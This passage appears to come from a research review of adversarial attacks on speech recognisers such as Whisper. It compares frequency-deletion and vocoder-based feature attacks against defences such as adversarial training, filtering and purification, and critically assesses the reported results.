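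Yang and colleagues' prefix check compares the transcript of the first half of a recording with that of the whole. It scored an AUC of only 0.527 against this attack, which makes sense because the attack has no finely tuned signal for the cut to disrupt.

The attack looked weaker in later tests on clearer speech. On LibriSpeech, Olivier and Raj found that it barely raised the WER above an SNR of 20 dB, the level at which the deleted components hold 1% of the recording's energy. At lower SNRs, the damage was easy to hear. They suspect that the attack works best on recordings that are already difficult to transcribe. *DistriBlock* (2023), which proposes a detector, reports that the attack is a real threat only at 10 dB, where it removes 10% of the energy.

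### Training on recordings with missing frequencies

Even a weak attack can show whether adversarial training carries over to other kinds of change. In Chen and colleagues' speaker recognition study, training a model on ten-step PGD attacks raised its accuracy by more than 53 percentage points against attacks that limit the change to each sample, but did not help against Kenansville.

Training on recordings with deletions has not worked well either. Abdullah and colleagues trained small models to recognise ten keywords from recordings with missing components. The models became less sensitive to the attack, but accuracy on ordinary speech fell from 85% to 78.6% with the mildest deletions and to 37.8% with the strongest. Abdullah and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it used only 200 test recordings per model. The models seem to have trained only on altered speech, so a mixture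 of ordinary and altered recordings might have reduced accuracy less. Chen and colleagues also added Kenansville examples to their training and describe the result as "not promising".

A larger test came from work on audio CAPTCHAs, which ask people to type spoken words, letters or digits to prove they are human. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Attacks as Defenses*, used a stronger attack that deletes the weak components and also flattens the strongest ones. They trained convolutional networks on 72,800 altered recordings, and the best network identified only about 51% of the sounds. They attribute this to the deleted frequencies differing even between two recordings of the same word, which leaves the network no stable pattern to learn.

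That figure may be too pessimistic for a modern recogniser. The networks had at most five layers, and the accuracy measure gave extra weight to sounds that a CAPTCHA designer would choose for being hard to recognise.

Adding noise defended against the original Kenansville attack better than adversarial training did. Gaussian noise puts some energy back into the frequencies that the attack empties. The attack could defeat Google's recogniser on more than 90% of recordings with less distortion than the phone codec causes, and adding noise reduced that to about half. But the test favoured the noise, because Abdullah and colleagues made 230 noisy versions of each recording and counted the attack as successful only if the recogniser output nothing for all of them. A denoiser did less well. *Perceptual-based deep-learning denoiser as a defense against adversarial attacks on ASR systems* (2021)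 reports an average improvement of 6% in word error rate, which was still 70% at 10 dB.

### Altering the features and rebuilding the speech

In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao and colleagues attack Whisper by changing a description of the speech. A network trained on untranscribed recordings turns the speech into a series of vectors $E(x)$ that reflect its sounds. The attack changes these vectors slightly, and a vocoder $V$ turns them back into audio:

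$$x' = V(E(x) + \delta), \qquad \|\delta\| \le 0.1\,\|E(x)\|.$$

This attack has the same form as AudioShield's but computes a new change for each recording. It searches for changes that make the correct transcript less likely, with a penalty on jitter and high-frequency noise. A size limit still applies to the vectors, but not directly to the waveform.

Liao and colleagues expected such changes to transfer well because different recognisers rely on similar information about speech sounds. They computed every attack on the undefended Whisper-small, using 999 LibriSpeech recordings, then tested defended versions on the same altered recordings. The figures are WER in percent.

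| Defence | No attack | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Muting sound | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 61.1 | 78.8 | 99.5 | 75.4 |
| Adversarial training: cross-entropy | 5.7 | 8.7 | 30.3 | 6.1 | 71.3 |
| Adversarial training: decoding trajectory | 5.7 | 8.1 | 30.9 | 6.1 | 67.2 |
| Adversarial training: margin weighting | 5.9 | 9.6 | 34.5 | 5.9 | 70.6 |
| Adversarial training: translation-invariant | 5.8 | 9.8 | 39.1 | 6.0 | 70.6 |
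| Low-pass filter | 6.5 | 16.3 | 42.0 | 7.5 | 68.4 |
| WaveGuard | 6.8 | 15.5 | 55.4 | 7.6 | 57.0 |
| AudioPure | 6.2 | 8.4 | 42.4 | 6.8 | 70.9 |
| Voting across number formats | 4.8 | 45.6 | 78.3 | 79.5 | 78.6 |

VMI-FGSM is a waveform attack designed to transfer between models. Two other waveform attacks in the study did less damage than VMI-FGSM in every row.

Adversarial training cut the WER under PGD from 61% to 8–10%, but the WER under the new attack was still 67–71%. The low-pass filter and AudioPure did little better. The new attack did only about as much damage as VMI-FGSM when the defence was WaveGuard or voting.

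The attack also transferred to other recognisers, though less well. Without a defence, the WER was 53% on Whisper-large, 42% on a wav2vec 2.0 model and 40% on HuBERT. In this test, switching to a quite different recogniser helped more than adversarially training the original one. AudioShield transferred even better. In tests by Jin and colleagues, its WER on Whisper-large-v3 was 97%, compared with 41% to 76% for three universal waveform attacks. However, it lowered the sound quality much more than Liao and colleagues' attack did.

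Results for Mandarin were similar, with character error rates between 65% and 75% under every defence. But some of the other figures look wrong. With AudioPure, the error rate was 27.7% for ordinary speech and only 6.0% for speech with the muting sound in front. Adding that sound should not make speech easier to transcribe, so the Mandarin results deserve less weight.

### Whether the words survive

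A high WER is little evidence of a successful attack if rebuilding the speech damages it for people and recognisers alike. Liao and colleagues checked for such damage by removing the part of the objective that attacks the recogniser and keeping the rest of the process. The WER was then 6.6%, about two percentage points higher than for the original recordings, so the vocoder is not the main cause of the errors.

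This control doesn't show that the attack needed a carefully chosen direction, because without the attack objective the process only makes the vectors smoother and the sound less harsh. A better control would add random changes of the same size to the vectors. If these also raised the WER to 70%, the finding would be more about Whisper's sensitivity to unusual speech than about adversarial attacks.

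Ten volunteers also listened to the recordings. They could not tell 86% of the altered recordings from the originals, and they noticed no significant distortion in 92% of those played without the originals. Their transcriptions had a WER of 5.5%. This is good evidence that the words remained intelligible, unless the volunteers had already heard clean versions of the sentences they transcribed. Liao and colleagues do not say whether they had.

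The attack also worked when played through a loudspeaker. Smartphones recorded 100 utterances by three people in an indoor room, and the WER was 78% for attacked speech and 7% for ordinary speech recorded in the same way. The test covered few voices and conditions, but the gap is far too large for playback to explain. Filters that rely on an attack becoming fragile after playback, like the one in Sadasivan and colleagues' tests, may help less against this attack.

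### An uneven comparison

The attack was untargeted, so these results do not show whether an attacker could make Whisper output a chosen command. But the attack did not use any knowledge of the defences, and an attacker who included the adversarially trained model or the purifier when computing the attack could probably do even more damage.

But the older attacks did not use this knowledge either, so their low scores make the defences look better than they are. As in the TransferBreaker tests, a model can resist attacks computed on the public original without being much less sensitive overall. VMI-FGSM still produced a WER of 30% to 39% on the same trained models, which suggests that PGD failed in large part because its attacks did not transfer.

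Work on other Whisper models supports the same conclusion. Nafez and colleagues ran PGD using the gradients of an adversarially trained Whisper-Medium and measured a WER of about 58% in Polish and Portuguese. An ordinary waveform attack with full access to the model can therefore come fairly close to what the new attack achieves without that access, although the models and languages differ.

The PGD attack also seems to have been weak to begin with. Liao and colleagues allowed it to change each sample by up to 0.02. If the speech has a typical level of 0.05, that permits an SNR as low as 8 dB. Olivier and Raj's PGD attack did more damage to the multilingual Whisper-small with a much fainter perturbation, at an SNR of 35 dB. Their attack ran for 200 steps, compared with 50 for Liao and colleagues', which may explain part of the difference.

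For each attack, Liao and colleagues chose the strongest setting that scored at least 2.5 on three automatic measures of sound quality. They had good reason not to give every attack the same size limit, since a limit on samples and a limit on vectors are not comparable. On one of the measures, ordinary speech scored 3.7, the new attack 3.5, PGD 3.1 and VMI-FGSM 2.5. By these measures, then, the new attack's greater success did not come from distorting the speech more.

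The defences are harder to assess because the paper hardly describes how they were set up. For the "translation-invariant" training, it cites a paper about an attack. In its tests, AudioPure raised the clean WER by less than two points, whereas the version that Kühne and colleagues tested severely damaged ordinary sentences, so the two versions must differ in some important way.

The table covers WaveGuard only as a filter, so it doesn't show how many attacks WaveGuard would have detected. Since its transformation lowered the WER by 18 points, it must have changed many of the transcripts, and the detector might have caught some of the attacks that the filter failed to repair.

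### Training on rebuilt speech

The obvious response is to include such recordings in adversarial training. In principle, this only requires limiting the size of changes to the vectors instead of the waveform. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022) had already suggested training on attacks both in the audio and in an internal representation. But neither Liao and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues trained a recogniser on their own attack, and no one appears to have published a test of this approach for speech recognition.

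The poor results with Kenansville are the closest evidence, but they may not carry over. Kenansville deletes components, and a model cannot learn to use the information lost with them. The rebuilt speech still contains enough information for people to transcribe nearly every word, so a recogniser should in principle be able to learn to do the same.

Computing time would be a problem because the attack takes about ten seconds per recording on one graphics card. Xie and colleagues report that LibriSpeech's 100-hour training set has about 28,500 recordings, so attacking each of them once would take about 80 hours. Ordinary adversarial training repeats this in every epoch because the model keeps changing. A defender could instead attack the public model once and reuse the recordings, but this would probably protect mainly against attackers who also use the public model. TransferBreaker's tests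 showed this limitation for waveform attacks.

A faster attack could make repeated training practical. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) trains a network to alter a codec's internal representation in a single pass of 0.007 seconds per recording. The attack lowered the accuracy of a classifier of spoken commands from 98.4% to 3.4%, whereas PGD lowered it to 54.4%. At that speed, altering 28,500 recordings would take just over three minutes. Full sentences would take longer than one-word commands, however, and the attacking network would need retraining as the recogniser improved.

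Even then, a recogniser might learn to cope with only one encoder and vocoder. An attacker could switch to another pair, much as attackers can now switch from waveform noise to rebuilt speech. A useful experiment would be to train a recogniser on recordings from one pair, then test it on attacks made with a different pair by an attacker who has full access to the trained model.
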